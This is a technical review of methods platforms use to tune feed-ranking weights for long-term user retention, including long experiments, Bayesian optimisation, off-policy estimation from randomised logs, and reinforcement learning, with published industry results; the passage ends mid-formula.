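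YouTube's 2012 move from clicks to watch time often appears alongside these cases, but it reportedly shows two metrics moving in opposite directions, with fewer clicks and better long-term retention, rather than one metric changing sign over time. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared recommending by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team had trained its system to maximise clicks and views had surged, but users were hopping quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. YouTube's public statements don't give the size of the retention effect. According to Fortune (2019), the company changed the recommendation system again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and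 dislikes.

Most participants at the 2026 workshop considered reversals rare, and thought that the literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Netflix researchers found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction, and found none.

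That is fairly reassuring for a choice between two sets of engagement weights. It is less reassuring for quality weights, because changes to content quality were one of the three areas where participants did expect reversals, along with aggressive monetisation in games and some pricing tests. Two months is also short compared with Facebook's two years. Teams tend to stop tests that look bad, so they would often end a test of a change like YouTube's demotion, which was losing watch time at three weeks, before it could enter the statistics.

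### Ranked against chronological feeds

The longest tests of ranking compare the normal feed with one that runs roughly newest first.

| Test | Design | Reported effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average |
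| Twitter, from 2016 | 1% of users, for years | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

These large effects are good evidence that ranking as a whole keeps people on the service for longer. The public evidence on retention itself is thinner. Cunningham notes that the accounts of the three Facebook and Instagram tests leave out daily active users. He gives a range of 1 to 9 per cent for the long-term effect on that metric but does not break it down by platform.

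Such tests provide very little information about individual weights, because each one changes the whole formula at once and yields a single number. In the two-signal example, a feed with a quality weight of 0.67 would beat an unranked feed by 4.24 per cent, and one with a quality weight of 1 would beat it by 4.23 per cent. Comparisons with the unranked feed would have to be almost impossibly precise to show which weight is better.

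No choice of weights on clicks and replies sorts posts by time, so a chronological feed isn't a point in the weight space, and testing one doesn't supply a value of V for fitting the surface. The chronological groups also kept parts of the ranking system. In 2018, Facebook left in its diversity rules, its quality rules and a rule that moved posts with new comments back up the feed. The measured gap is therefore the value of the parts Facebook removed, not of the whole ranking system or of the engagement weights alone.

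### Projecting the long run from staggered starts

When long tests are slow and short ones miss most of the effect, a platform could try to estimate how the effect grows and extrapolate. One approach compares users who entered the test on different days. On day 10, for example, the platform can compare people who have had the new weights for ten days with people getting them for the first time. Both groups see the same system on the same date, so the difference measures the effect of ten days of exposure.

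Earlier methods used only some of these comparisons. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, use all of them. Ten days of exposure can be measured on day 10 with the users who started on day 0, on day 11 with those who started on day 1, and so on. They average the estimates, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its variance, and repeat this for every length of exposure. Then they fit the curve

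f(t) = γ + αe^(−βt)

to the total effect after t days. As t grows, the last term vanishes and leaves γ, the long-run effect.

They also fit separate curves for how many users remain active in each arm, which makes the method relevant to retention. In one set of simulations, a new advertisement raised clicks per active user by 0.32 in the first week and had almost no long-run effect on that metric (0.02). It also drove users away, and the total effect, including their lost future clicks, was −0.70 per user.

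The method's confidence intervals for the learning curve were half as wide as those of one earlier method and about a third as wide as those of another. Its estimates of the long-run effect were only slightly better, with an average error of 0.13 compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for the earlier methods, presumably because much of the remaining error comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

That would be a bigger problem for ranking weights. The simulations added artificial effects to 14 days of real click data, and in the main comparison those effects had half-lives of about one to seven days, so most of the change happened during the test. With a half-life of a month, two weeks of data cover only the nearly straight beginning of the curve. A long-run effect of 0.10 per cent with a half-life of 30 days and one of 0.185 per cent with a half-life of 60 days would both reach 0.028 per cent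 on day 14. On day 7 they would differ by less than 0.001 percentage points, so no feasible test could tell them apart in two weeks.

The early and late starters must also be alike, which the simulations ensured by assigning start dates at random. In an ordinary test, heavy users start first, so a platform would have to randomise start dates itself by keeping some users on the old weights at first.

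### What a long test costs

The most direct harm is to users who get the worse ranking. If a new weight set lowers next-day retention by a relative 1 per cent, from 60 to 59.4 per cent, about 64,000 fewer people in an arm of 10.7 million return each day for as long as the test runs. A platform can stop early when the harm is obvious, but then it can't see whether the effect would have reversed. Keeping users on an old system does similar harm when the new one is better.

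Long tests also limit how many other tests a platform can run. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Many of these can share users, but two tests that set the same ranking weights can't. A service with 500 million daily users has room for at most 46 arms of 10.7 million users each, and a six-month test that filled them all would leave no room for another test of the same weights until it ended.

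The production system also changes during a long test. X changed its weight on "not interested" at least four times between August and early December 2026. If a platform freezes the control group's weights at the start of a six-month test, it ends up comparing the new weights with a set it has already abandoned. If it updates the control group along with everyone else, the comparison has no fixed baseline. Retraining the prediction models can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same, because a reply weight of 5 has a different effect once the model predicts twice as many replies. Many long-running holdouts also accumulate new features, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of those features as an unsolved problem.

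They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Choosing weights takes several such tests in sequence, each round building on the last. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at two to four rounds when each lasts several weeks.

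## Searching many weight sets with few experiments

A platform that can run only a few rounds of long experiments has to use each arm to learn about weight sets it hasn't tested. It can do this if similar weight sets produce similar retention. The platform can then fit a statistical model to the results from the tested sets, and use it to predict retention for the others and choose which to test next.

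### How the space grows

Suppose a platform tries a low, a medium and a high value of each weight. Two weights give nine combinations, and ten give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Detecting a 0.1 per cent relative change in a 60 per cent retention rate requires about 10.7 million users per arm, so testing every combination would require about 630 billion users.

A smooth surface has far fewer unknowns. A full quadratic surface in *d* weights is

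V(*w*) = β₀ + Σ βᵢwᵢ + Σ βᵢᵢwᵢ² + Σ βᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. It has one constant, a slope and a curvature for each weight, and an interaction for each pair. For ten weights that makes 1 + 10 + 10 + 45 = 66 coefficients, and in general (*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)/2.

| Weights free to vary | Combinations at three levels | Coefficients in a quadratic surface |
|---|---|---|
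| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 14 | 4,782,969 | 120 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 231 |
| 59 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1,830 |

The last row corresponds to the roughly sixty predictions in X's current code, with one weight fixed to set the scale. At that size, even the quadratic has too many coefficients to estimate easily, and it leaves out the hundreds of adjustments that platforms add to the sum.

### Fitting one surface to all the arms

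Cunningham proposes a simple design in which, for each weight, a third of users get a value slightly below the current one, a third get the current value and a third get a value slightly above it. The platform splits users independently for each weight. He calls the low and high groups "weather stations" because they stay in place permanently and show which way conditions are changing.

With ten weights, the splits spread users across all 59,049 combinations. On a service with 500 million daily users, each combination gets about 8,500 people, and the standard error of its next-day retention is about half a percentage point, which is too imprecise to judge any combination on its own results. But 167 million people have the high reply weight and another 167 million have the low one, with the same mixture of the other nine weights in both groups. Comparing these groups can detect a retention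 difference as small as 0.015 percentage points. The same users provide an equally precise comparison for each of the other nine weights. Ten separate experiments would each get a tenth of the users, so the smallest difference they could detect would be about three times as large.

The same logic applies to the whole surface. If a platform fits *p* coefficients to data from *N* users by least squares, the variance of the fitted retention, averaged over those users, is *p*σ²/*N*. If it divides the users equally among *K* arms and treats each arm separately, the variance is *K*σ²/*N*. For equal precision, fitting the surface needs *p*/*K* as many users. With 66 coefficients and 59,049 combinations, the requirement falls from 630 billion users to about 700 million, which is still more than the service has. In the best case described earlier, where 14 days of prior data cut the requirement to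 0.67 million users per arm, the total would be about 44 million.

Cunningham would review the results once a month and move a production weight towards whichever group is doing better. He concedes that other algorithms are more efficient, but he prefers this one because he has seen several tuning projects fail because they became too complex, or end without a worthwhile improvement.

### What smoothness assumes

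The saving depends on the surface having roughly the shape the platform assumes. In the two-signal example, the best quality weight was 0.81. A quadratic through the exact retention gains at weights of 0, 1 and 2 peaks at 1.16, and using that weight would lose 0.13 percentage points of retention. A quadratic through the gains at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 peaks at 0.89 and would lose only 0.01 points. Closely spaced arms give a better fit, but the bend in the curve is about a quarter as large across the narrower range, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 18 times as many users.

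For a single request, retention changes in steps as the weights change. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ranking changes only when one item's score overtakes another's. In the earlier example with two posts, the order stays the same as the reply weight rises from 2 to 4.9, then flips at 5. Other pairs of posts flip at other values, so averaging over millions of requests turns these steps into a gradual slope. Feng and colleagues give this as the reason that smooth models fit experiments at Meta well. A smooth surface can still have more than one peak, so a search that only climbs from the current weights may stop at a lower peak.

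### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is the most common way to automate the search. It fits a model to the results of the arms tested so far, uses the model to choose the next arms, and repeats. *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook applied it to A/B tests.

The platform first tests weight sets spread across the range it is willing to consider. In one search that tuned compiler settings, Facebook chose the first 30 of 100 configurations at random.

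**The model.** The platform then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible surfaces. The Gaussian process needs no fixed formula such as a quadratic. The analyst specifies how strongly the outcomes of two weight sets *x* and *x′* should be correlated, given the distance between them. A standard choice is

k(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−‖*x* − *x′*‖² / 2θ²)

where θ, the length scale, controls how quickly the correlation fades. The software estimates θ from the data.

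Suppose the platform expects retention to vary across the weight space with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. It tests one arm and measures retention 0.10 points above average, with a standard error of 0.05. The model then predicts the following:

| Distance from the tested arm | Correlation | Predicted retention, relative to average | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
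| 0 | 1.00 | +0.080 | 0.045 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | +0.049 | 0.084 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | +0.011 | 0.099 |

Even at the tested weights, the prediction is lower than the measurement, because a high reading is probably partly luck. For weights two length scales away, the test result has almost no effect on the prediction.

The **acquisition function** scores each untested weight set by how useful it would be to test. A popular one is expected improvement, the average of max(0, f(*x*) − f(*x\**)), where *x\** is the best weight set tested so far. Suppose the best is at +0.08. A nearby weight set with a prediction of +0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.0008. A distant one with a prediction of +0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08 has an expected improvement of 0.016. The platform would test the distant one because it has a much better chance of being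 far above the current best.

Noise complicates this calculation because the platform can't be sure which arm is best or how good it is. Letham and colleagues therefore average the improvement over many simulated versions of the results, each consistent with the data. They found that simpler fixes performed poorly at the noise levels typical of A/B tests.

Facebook's tests could take a week or longer, so the company often ran up to 50 arms in parallel. When the results arrive, the platform refits the model and chooses the next batch of arms.

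In principle, the search ends once the model's estimate of the best weights has little uncertainty. When each round takes weeks, the platform will usually run out of time before then.

### Early systems at LinkedIn and Facebook

Letham and colleagues wrote that Facebook routinely tuned up to 20 parameters together. The six parameters in their published ranking example controlled how an indexer gathered content for the prediction models and were not the weights in the value model.

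LinkedIn's system, by contrast, tuned feed weights. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, searched over two weights to maximise the proportion of feed sessions with a like, comment or share, while allowing two other metrics to fall by no more than 1 per cent. They used a form of Thompson sampling, which draws each weight set with the probability that it is the best, according to the current model. Each hour, LinkedIn updated the model and assigned members weight sets drawn from it.

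The algorithm also tried some weight sets chosen at random from the whole space, without using the model. In one published run, the search started with ten points and began to settle within five iterations, but another random point revealed a higher peak. The estimate was stable by the 30th iteration. LinkedIn reported that 36 hours of this search produced better results than the best weights engineers had found in seven days of manual tuning.

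A later LinkedIn project shows how hard it can be to tune even one weight. In *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*, Varela and Li wanted to find the click weight that would produce the most likes, comments and shares without changing the number of clicks. They first tested 31 values, but the results for likes, comments and shares were mostly noise. Testing 15 values over a wider range revealed a trend. They then tried to collect more data around the most promising values, but clicks varied by up to 12 per cent from one day to the next, so the new results didn't match the old ones.

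LinkedIn eventually stopped measuring likes, comments and shares, the outcome it wanted to maximise. These fell as the click weight rose, while clicks increased, so the best permitted weight was the one that kept clicks exactly at the baseline. LinkedIn could find that weight by testing ten values on 5 per cent of traffic for two days. This sensible solution depended on a known trade-off between two metrics and a fixed target for one of them, and a platform searching for maximum retention usually has neither.

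Day-to-day changes also cause problems for searches with several fixed arms. In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated 241 settings based on 78 real experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS. Adaptive algorithms, which send more users to arms that look promising, often did worse than an equal split because they reacted to temporary early results. One version of Thompson sampling beat the equal split in only 51.8 per cent of settings, while Che and colleagues' method, which plans the remaining batches in advance, beat it in 60.5 per cent.

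### Long and short experiments side by side

Feng and colleagues report that an ordinary search at Meta allows only a few rounds of experiments, each with 8 to 64 arms. Four two-week rounds would take eight weeks. Feng and colleagues shorten the search by running two kinds of experiment at the same time on separate groups of users.

The long experiment runs weight sets spread across the space for about two weeks. Meanwhile, a series of short experiments tests other weight sets for a few days each. After each short experiment, Bayesian optimisation chooses the next weight sets to test based on their predicted long-term results. The whole search takes as long as one long experiment.

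To make those predictions, Feng and colleagues use a multi-task Gaussian process, which treats each experiment as a separate task. The covariance between the outcome of weight set *x* in experiment *t* and that of *x′* in experiment *t′* is

k((*t*, *x*), (*t′*, *x′*)) = K(*t*, *t′*) × kₓ(*x*, *x′*)

The first factor measures how closely the two experiments' results are related, and the second measures how similar the weight sets are. If short-term and long-term outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the result of a short test one length scale away from a weight set has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.61, or about 0.49, with the long-term outcome at that weight set. The model estimates K from the data, so short-term results have less influence if they predict long-term outcomes poorly.

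The multi-task model uses the same kₓ for every outcome. That causes trouble if, say, clicks change quickly with a weight that barely affects long-term use. Adding an unsuitable proxy can then make the predictions worse than having no proxy at all. For searches with many proxies, Feng and colleagues offer a target-aware model:

f_L(*x*) = g(*x*) + Σ aₛfₛ(*x*)

Here f_L is the long-term outcome, each fₛ is a separate Gaussian process fitted to one proxy, and g covers whatever the proxies miss. The coefficients aₛ determine how much each proxy contributes and are separate from the ranking weights. The model shrinks each coefficient towards zero unless its proxy helps to predict the long-term results. The proxies can include offline simulations as well as short-term metrics.

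Short experiments also have a carry-over problem, since users who have just left one arm may still be reacting to it. Meta randomly reassigns users to arms for each short experiment, so every new arm gets a similar mix of people from the old ones, and the leftover effects add noise without favouring any arm. For retention, though, users' slow reaction to previous feeds is much of what the platform wants to measure. Users in the short experiments spend at most a few days on one weight set, so only the long experiment can show habits forming over weeks.

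Feng and colleagues also tested experiments lasting only four hours. Because behaviour varies with the time of day, they added a 24-hour cycle to the model. On real data, this improved the likelihood (how well the predicted probabilities fit the results) for 12 engagement metrics but reduced the squared error for only six.

They report that the parallel design saved over 60 per cent of elapsed time and over 60 per cent of experimental resources, compared with running a few long experiments in sequence. The time saving is plausible, since replacing three equally long rounds with one saves 67 per cent. Meta credits its experimentation system with more than 30 major launches a year. These figures show that Meta finds the method useful and less resource-intensive, but they don't measure how much the chosen weights improved retention.

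### What the Instagram benchmarks test

Meta's strongest published evidence on ranking weights comes from two simulated searches based on Instagram's Feed.

| | 7 weights | 10 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying data | 800 points from an offline simulator that replays real traffic | 582 arms over 16 days, each running for four hours |
| Objective | Weighted combination of four engagement metrics, with penalties for large falls | The same kind of combination, with three engagement metrics |
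| Arms available to each search | 32 | 48 |
| Simulated time for effects to develop | 15 days | 15 days |

Feng and colleagues fitted a surface to each dataset and treated it as the truth. They ran each search method on it for 20 simulated days and repeated this 25 times. The parallel design found clearly better weights than a sequence of short experiments, and the target-aware model sped up the search further.

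The data contain no long-term outcomes, so Feng and colleagues generated the changes over time with a formula. It multiplies each arm's true effect by a fraction that rises towards 1 at a rate set by two of the weights. If both weights are in the middle of their range, the arm shows 25 per cent of its effect on day 2 and 98 per cent on day 14. Raising one of them from its lowest to its highest value increases the day-2 share from 8 to 56 per cent. The parallel design beat a search that uses only short tests, but such a search would often prefer the wrong arms under this formula. The figures don't compare the parallel design with a traditional series of long experiments.

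In these simulations, effects grow at different speeds but never change sign, so a method that works here might fail when an effect reverses, as one did in Facebook's integrity holdout. The long experiment would correct for a reversal only if it happened within about two weeks, when an effect with a one-month half-life has reached only 28 per cent of its final size.

Some of the evidence comes from real outcomes. In one Meta experiment, Feng and colleagues removed each long-term result in turn and predicted it from the rest of the data. A model with only short-term results was badly biased, while the multi-task model's predictions were much closer to the actual results. This is good evidence that the method can use a few days of data to predict results at about two weeks. Predicting six-month results from two-week results remains untested, as does using retention as the objective.

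Using retention as the metric would also make the search noisier. Feng and colleagues warn engineers against metrics that are causally far from the change they are making, such as daily active users when tuning a phone's cache. Ranking weights are closer to retention than a cache is, but they have the same problem. At 10.7 million users per arm, 64 arms would need 685 million users. A shared model reduces that number, but it still has to estimate the same small differences.

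### Automated tuning today

Weighted formulas remain common. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a new prediction model, but LinkedIn still uses weights to combine the model's predictions. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou among the companies that automatically search for the weights in such formulas, and note that the search gets harder with each added weight.

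YouTube also tuned its formula with Bayesian optimisation, then replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to maximise long-term satisfaction. The first version of the network beat the tuned formula by 0.21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.38. The network can represent relationships that a fixed formula can't, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that Bayesian optimisation had chosen poor parameters.

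*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that targeted retention directly. It used reinforcement learning, which learns from the delayed results of its own choices, to choose weights for each request. Kuaishou compared it with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples weight sets and moves towards the best ones. The system's lead in daily active users grew for months and settled at 0.2 per cent after day 100. Some of this growth may have come from further training rather than from users responding slowly, but in either case a two-week test would have missed much of the gain.

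Other companies search more often but with less direct evidence. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that regularly recalculates its weights, for example daily, by searching a grid with an offline estimator. Cheng and colleagues tuned seven parameters at Shopee, an online marketplace, by running 5,000 offline trials every four hours. In one market, the offline score for sales rose from 18 to 42 per cent above the baseline, while actual sales moved between 3.6 per cent below it and 9.2 per cent above. A platform can therefore search thousands of weight sets offline, but how well its chosen set performs will depend on how accurately the offline score predicts actual results.

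In 2026, companies began using language models to propose the settings. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google Discover, a personalised content feed, in which one AI agent suggests weights and another criticises them. A person reviews each experiment before it starts, and the agents use the results for their next suggestions. In the ranking stage, the chosen weights raised two engagement metrics by 0.62 and 0.19 per cent. The published results don't include retention.

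Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, report that an agent at Kuaishou finished five rounds of tuning in eight days, while human experts took ten rounds and 14 days. The agent's final strategy raised sales by 4.8 per cent (confidence interval 2.4 to 7.3) and the experts' by 2.7 per cent (−0.2 to 5.6). The agent was clearly faster, but the intervals are wide, so its strategy may not have been better. Rounds of one or two days also suit sales much better than retention.

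### Who chooses the candidates

Feng and colleagues see manual tuning by experts as the real alternative to Bayesian optimisation. In their experience, automated search gives better results, shows the trade-offs more clearly, and frees the experts for more interesting work. Cunningham considers the algorithm much less important. He argues that experiments solve only the low-dimensional part of the problem, because people have already used judgement and observational data to narrow an enormous range of possible policies to a few candidates.

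Both accounts fit the published practice. Once a team has chosen ten weights, a range for each and a clear objective, an algorithm can combine the results of dozens of experiment arms far better than a person looking at a dashboard, but people still make those initial choices. At Meta, when rounds last a few days, staff often review the objective and trade-offs before the next batch. Feng and colleagues say new users of the system commonly forget to include an important constraint. Some platforms do more by hand. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a short-video platform whose engineers manually set both the shape of the ranking formula and its parameters.

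Cunningham thinks the hard part is choosing which parameters to tune, and the size of production formulas supports his view. A platform with 59 free weights has about 63 billion ways to pick ten of them. Bayesian optimisation can find good values for those ten, but it leaves the other 49 unchanged, and if one of those matters most for retention, the search won't show it.

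## Randomising weights across users and learning from the logs

A search that compares arms divides all its users among a few dozen weight sets. A platform could instead give each user a different set, drawn at random from a distribution centred on the production weights. It would keep each user's weights fixed for a few weeks and log them along with whether the user came back. From that log, it could estimate how any nearby weight set would have performed by giving more influence to users whose weights were similar to that set. This method is called off-policy estimation, where a "policy" is any rule for choosing weights.

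### Reweighting the log

Let π₀(*w*) be the probability with which the platform drew weight set *w*, and π(*w*) its probability under the rule the platform wants to evaluate. For user *i*, ρᵢ = π(*w*ᵢ)/π₀(*w*ᵢ) is the ratio of the two and *r*ᵢ is the user's retention. The inverse-propensity estimator is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ ρᵢ*r*ᵢ

If the new rule would use a weight set twice as often as the experiment did, each user who received that set counts twice. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the estimate averages to the true value.

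Suppose only the reply weight varies, and the platform wants to know what would happen if it gave half its users a weight of 5 and half a weight of 6. It has logs from 1,000 users:

| Reply weight | Chance in the experiment | Users | Returned | Chance under the new rule | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 240 | 144 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 500 | 305 | 50% | 1 |
| 6 | 25% | 260 | 169 | 50% | 2 |

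The estimator gives (305 + 2 × 169)/1,000, or 64.3 per cent. That is a little high. The return rates were 61 per cent at a weight of 5 and 65 per cent at 6, which average 63 per cent. The error arises because 260 users happened to draw a 6 when the platform expected 250. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by N:

V̂ = Σ ρᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Here that is 643/1,020, or 63.0 per cent. This version has a slight bias in small samples but usually much less variance.

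Both estimators require common support, which means the experiment must have had some chance of drawing every weight set the new rule might use. If the new rule included a reply weight of 7, which the experiment could not draw, the log would contain no users with that weight and the ratio would have a zero denominator.

Reweighting also reduces precision. A common measure of the remaining precision is the effective sample size, (Σρᵢ)²/Σρᵢ². In the example it is 1,020²/1,540, or about 676, so the 1,000 logged users are about as informative as 676 users assigned directly to the new rule.

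### Weight sets that nobody drew

A platform normally wants to evaluate a single set of ranking weights. Because weights are continuous, almost certainly no user drew exactly that set. Kallus (2018) points out in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* that a method that keeps only exact matches would then reject practically every observation. He instead uses a kernel, a function that gives each observation more influence the closer its weights are to the target set.

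With a normal kernel, the platform estimates retention as if it were going to draw weights from a narrow normal distribution around the target set *w*:

π(*w*ᵢ) ∝ exp(−‖*w*ᵢ − *w*‖² / 2*h*²)

It then deploys *w* itself. The bandwidth *h* determines how close a user's weights must be to *w* to count. A small bandwidth leaves a small effective sample, while a large one gives an average over the whole neighbourhood of *w*. Suppose there are eight weights, and moving any one of them away from its best value by one standard deviation of the draws lowers retention by 0.04 percentage points, with the loss growing as the square of the distance. With a bandwidth of half a standard deviation, the estimate for the best set of weights is then 0.08 points too low. If retention is exactly quadratic in the weights, every other estimate is too low by the same amount and comparisons are still correct, but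 otherwise they may not be.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as more weights are randomised. The next table applies the formula to 4.5 million users, with normal draws and the same bandwidth.

| Weights randomised | Effective users, target at the centre | Effective users, target one standard deviation away on every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 860,000 | 88,000 |
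| 8 | 165,000 | 1,700 |
| 14 | 14,000 | 5 |

With eight weights and 60 per cent retention, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points at the centre and 1.2 points at the more distant set. The improvement the platform hopes to find may be 0.06 points.

Drawing ranking weights at random removes confounding, because loyal users don't cluster at one end of the range. The platform also knows the probability of each draw exactly. Retention is still noisy, since people come and go for reasons unrelated to the feed. Correcting the logs with probability ratios adds to this noise by counting some users many times over.

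One can also fit a response surface to the same log. If retention is quadratic in the eight weights, the fitted surface gives the precision of 900,000 users at the centre and about 120,000 at the distant set. This is a large gain over the kernel, but the precision at the distant set comes partly from users elsewhere in the weight space. If the assumed shape is wrong, the estimate there would be wrong while appearing precise. The kernel relies much less on an assumed shape, so it provides almost no information about weights that the draws rarely reached.

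### Choosing the distribution

Drawing each weight uniformly, for example from within 20 per cent of its production value, is easy to implement and common in practice. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) advises against this when several weights vary at once.

One reason is that the range of weights has a hard edge. A normal kernel extends beyond any fixed range, so it gives some probability to weight sets that the experiment could never draw, which violates common support. The ratios then no longer average 1, and the inverse-propensity estimator becomes biased. Self-normalisation doesn't solve the problem. For a target outside the range, it still produces an estimate, but this is an average over users near the edge, and an algorithm searching for the highest estimate can move outside the range.

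Jeunen and colleagues also argue that uniform draws rarely land near the production weights in high dimensions. With one weight, 80 per cent of draws fall within the middle 80 per cent of the range. With eight, only about 17 per cent of draws (0.8⁸) have every weight within that middle range. They put the share at 75 per cent for normal draws.

That comparison is biased towards the normal distribution because the one it uses is also narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.2 against 0.29 for the uniform distribution. A uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 would also put every draw inside the same region. The uniform distribution's hard edge is therefore the better argument for normal draws, and how widely to spread them is a separate decision.

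Drawing weights from a wider range shows how retention responds to more of the possible settings, but it gives more users a bad feed. In the example where a one-standard-deviation change in any weight lowers retention by 0.04 percentage points, randomising eight weights around the best set would lower average retention by 0.32 points. Among 4.5 million users, about 14,400 fewer would return each day.

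### The ShareChat study

Jeunen and colleagues applied the method to two short-video platforms with over 160 million monthly users each. The prediction model estimated nine kinds of behaviour, such as views, likes and shares. The existing weights had come from a search for the set whose scores correlated best with retention, followed by rounds of manual tuning. They then randomised the weights for 4.5 million users and logged those users' behaviour for three weeks.

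They then looked for the weight set with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, because this bound penalises noisy estimates. Maximising the estimate itself would favour sets that looked good because a few users with a large effect on it happened to return.

This method works only if the confidence intervals are accurate, and the usual formula makes them too narrow when a few users dominate. Jeunen and colleagues therefore replace the sample size N in the formula with a smaller number that depends on the effective sample size. In their most cautious version, the effective sample size is one divided by the largest share of the total weighted reward that comes from a single user. If that share is a tenth, the effective sample size is 10, however many users are in the log. In simulations with five weights, the correction reduced the number of observations needed for reliable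 95 per cent intervals by a factor of about 60 on average.

The team still could not tell from the log whether the new weights improved retention. With retained users as the reward, the estimated effect was positive, but the interval included gains of up to 300 per cent, which no ranking change could plausibly deliver. The team also tried a learnt reward, a combination of metrics trained on past A/B tests to detect differences more reliably. With a kernel bandwidth of about 0.1, the new weights did significantly better on that measure.

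Jeunen and colleagues then tested learnt weights against production weights for 14 days on each platform. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the relative change, widened to allow for testing several metrics.

| Metric | Platform A, one global weight set, 6.4 million users | Platform B, separate weights for each feed, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (return the next day) | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
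| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

On platform A, the method increased the reward it optimised and the number of heavy users, but the test showed no change in retention. The interval rules out a gain of more than 0.07 per cent during those two weeks. This is good evidence that estimates from randomised logs can predict the direction of a live result, but it does not suggest that the new weights improve retention.

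The test on Platform B provides direct evidence on retention, although the interval only just excludes zero. The new system also had a separate weight set for each feed, so some of the gain may have come from that flexibility. Neither test compared the method with Bayesian optimisation using the same number of users, so we don't know whether randomising across users is the more efficient search. If the effect on retention is slow, 14 days may capture only a small part of it.

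A follow-up by Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, makes better use of the same kind of log. A platform deciding whether to launch needs the difference between the new weights and the production weights, so they estimate that directly:

(1/N) Σ [(π(*w*ᵢ) − πₚ(*w*ᵢ)) / π₀(*w*ᵢ)] *r*ᵢ

where πₚ is the production rule. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. When the two rules are similar, many of the same users count towards both estimates and much of their luck cancels out. In simulations, this gave narrower intervals and detected more real differences.

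Another 14-day test, with 14.8 million users, used weights learnt this way. The learnt reward rose by 0.14 to 0.32 per cent, but the interval for retention was −0.04 to +0.06 per cent. The optimised reward rose in all three tests, but retention clearly rose in only one. The estimator appears to work, but the link between the learnt reward and retention remains weak or too small to measure in two weeks.

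### Setting the weights at every request

So far, each user has kept one weight set. Reinforcement learning can instead change the weights each time the app requests more items. The *state* is the information available about the user at that moment, the *action* is the choice of weight set, and the *reward* is the outcome to be improved. *Exploration* means deliberately trying weights other than those currently estimated to be best.

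*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* describes RLUR, the Kuaishou system that beat a cross-entropy search on daily active users. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system at Tencent, another Chinese technology company.

| | Kuaishou's RLUR | Tencent |
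|---|---|---|
| State | Profile, feedback from the last three requests, context, candidate videos | Profile, interactions with the last 500 videos |
| Action | 8 weights, each from 0 to 4 | 12 weights |
| Reward | Time until the next visit, plus watch time and interactions | Watch time, completion and interactions within the session |
| Exploration | Normal noise around the preferred weights, and a bonus for unfamiliar user histories | Half random draws, half small normal noise around the preferred weights |
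| Live comparison | Cross-entropy search, over 100 days | Bayesian optimisation, one month |
| Result | Next-day retention +0.053%, seven-day retention +0.063%, app openings +0.45% | App time +2.2%, rate of positive interactions +9.1% |

Only Kuaishou's reward includes return visits. Tencent chose the weights in its reward by analysing which behaviours correlated with time later spent in the app, but its system counts rewards only until the end of the session. *UnifiedRL* (2024) also adds up rewards within a session.

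RLUR has to connect a return on Tuesday to requests made on Monday. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict Q(*s*, *a*), the total waiting time before future visits if the system uses weights *a* in state *s*. At the last request of a session, the critic's target is

Q(*s*, *a*) = T + 0.95 Q(*s*′, *a*′)

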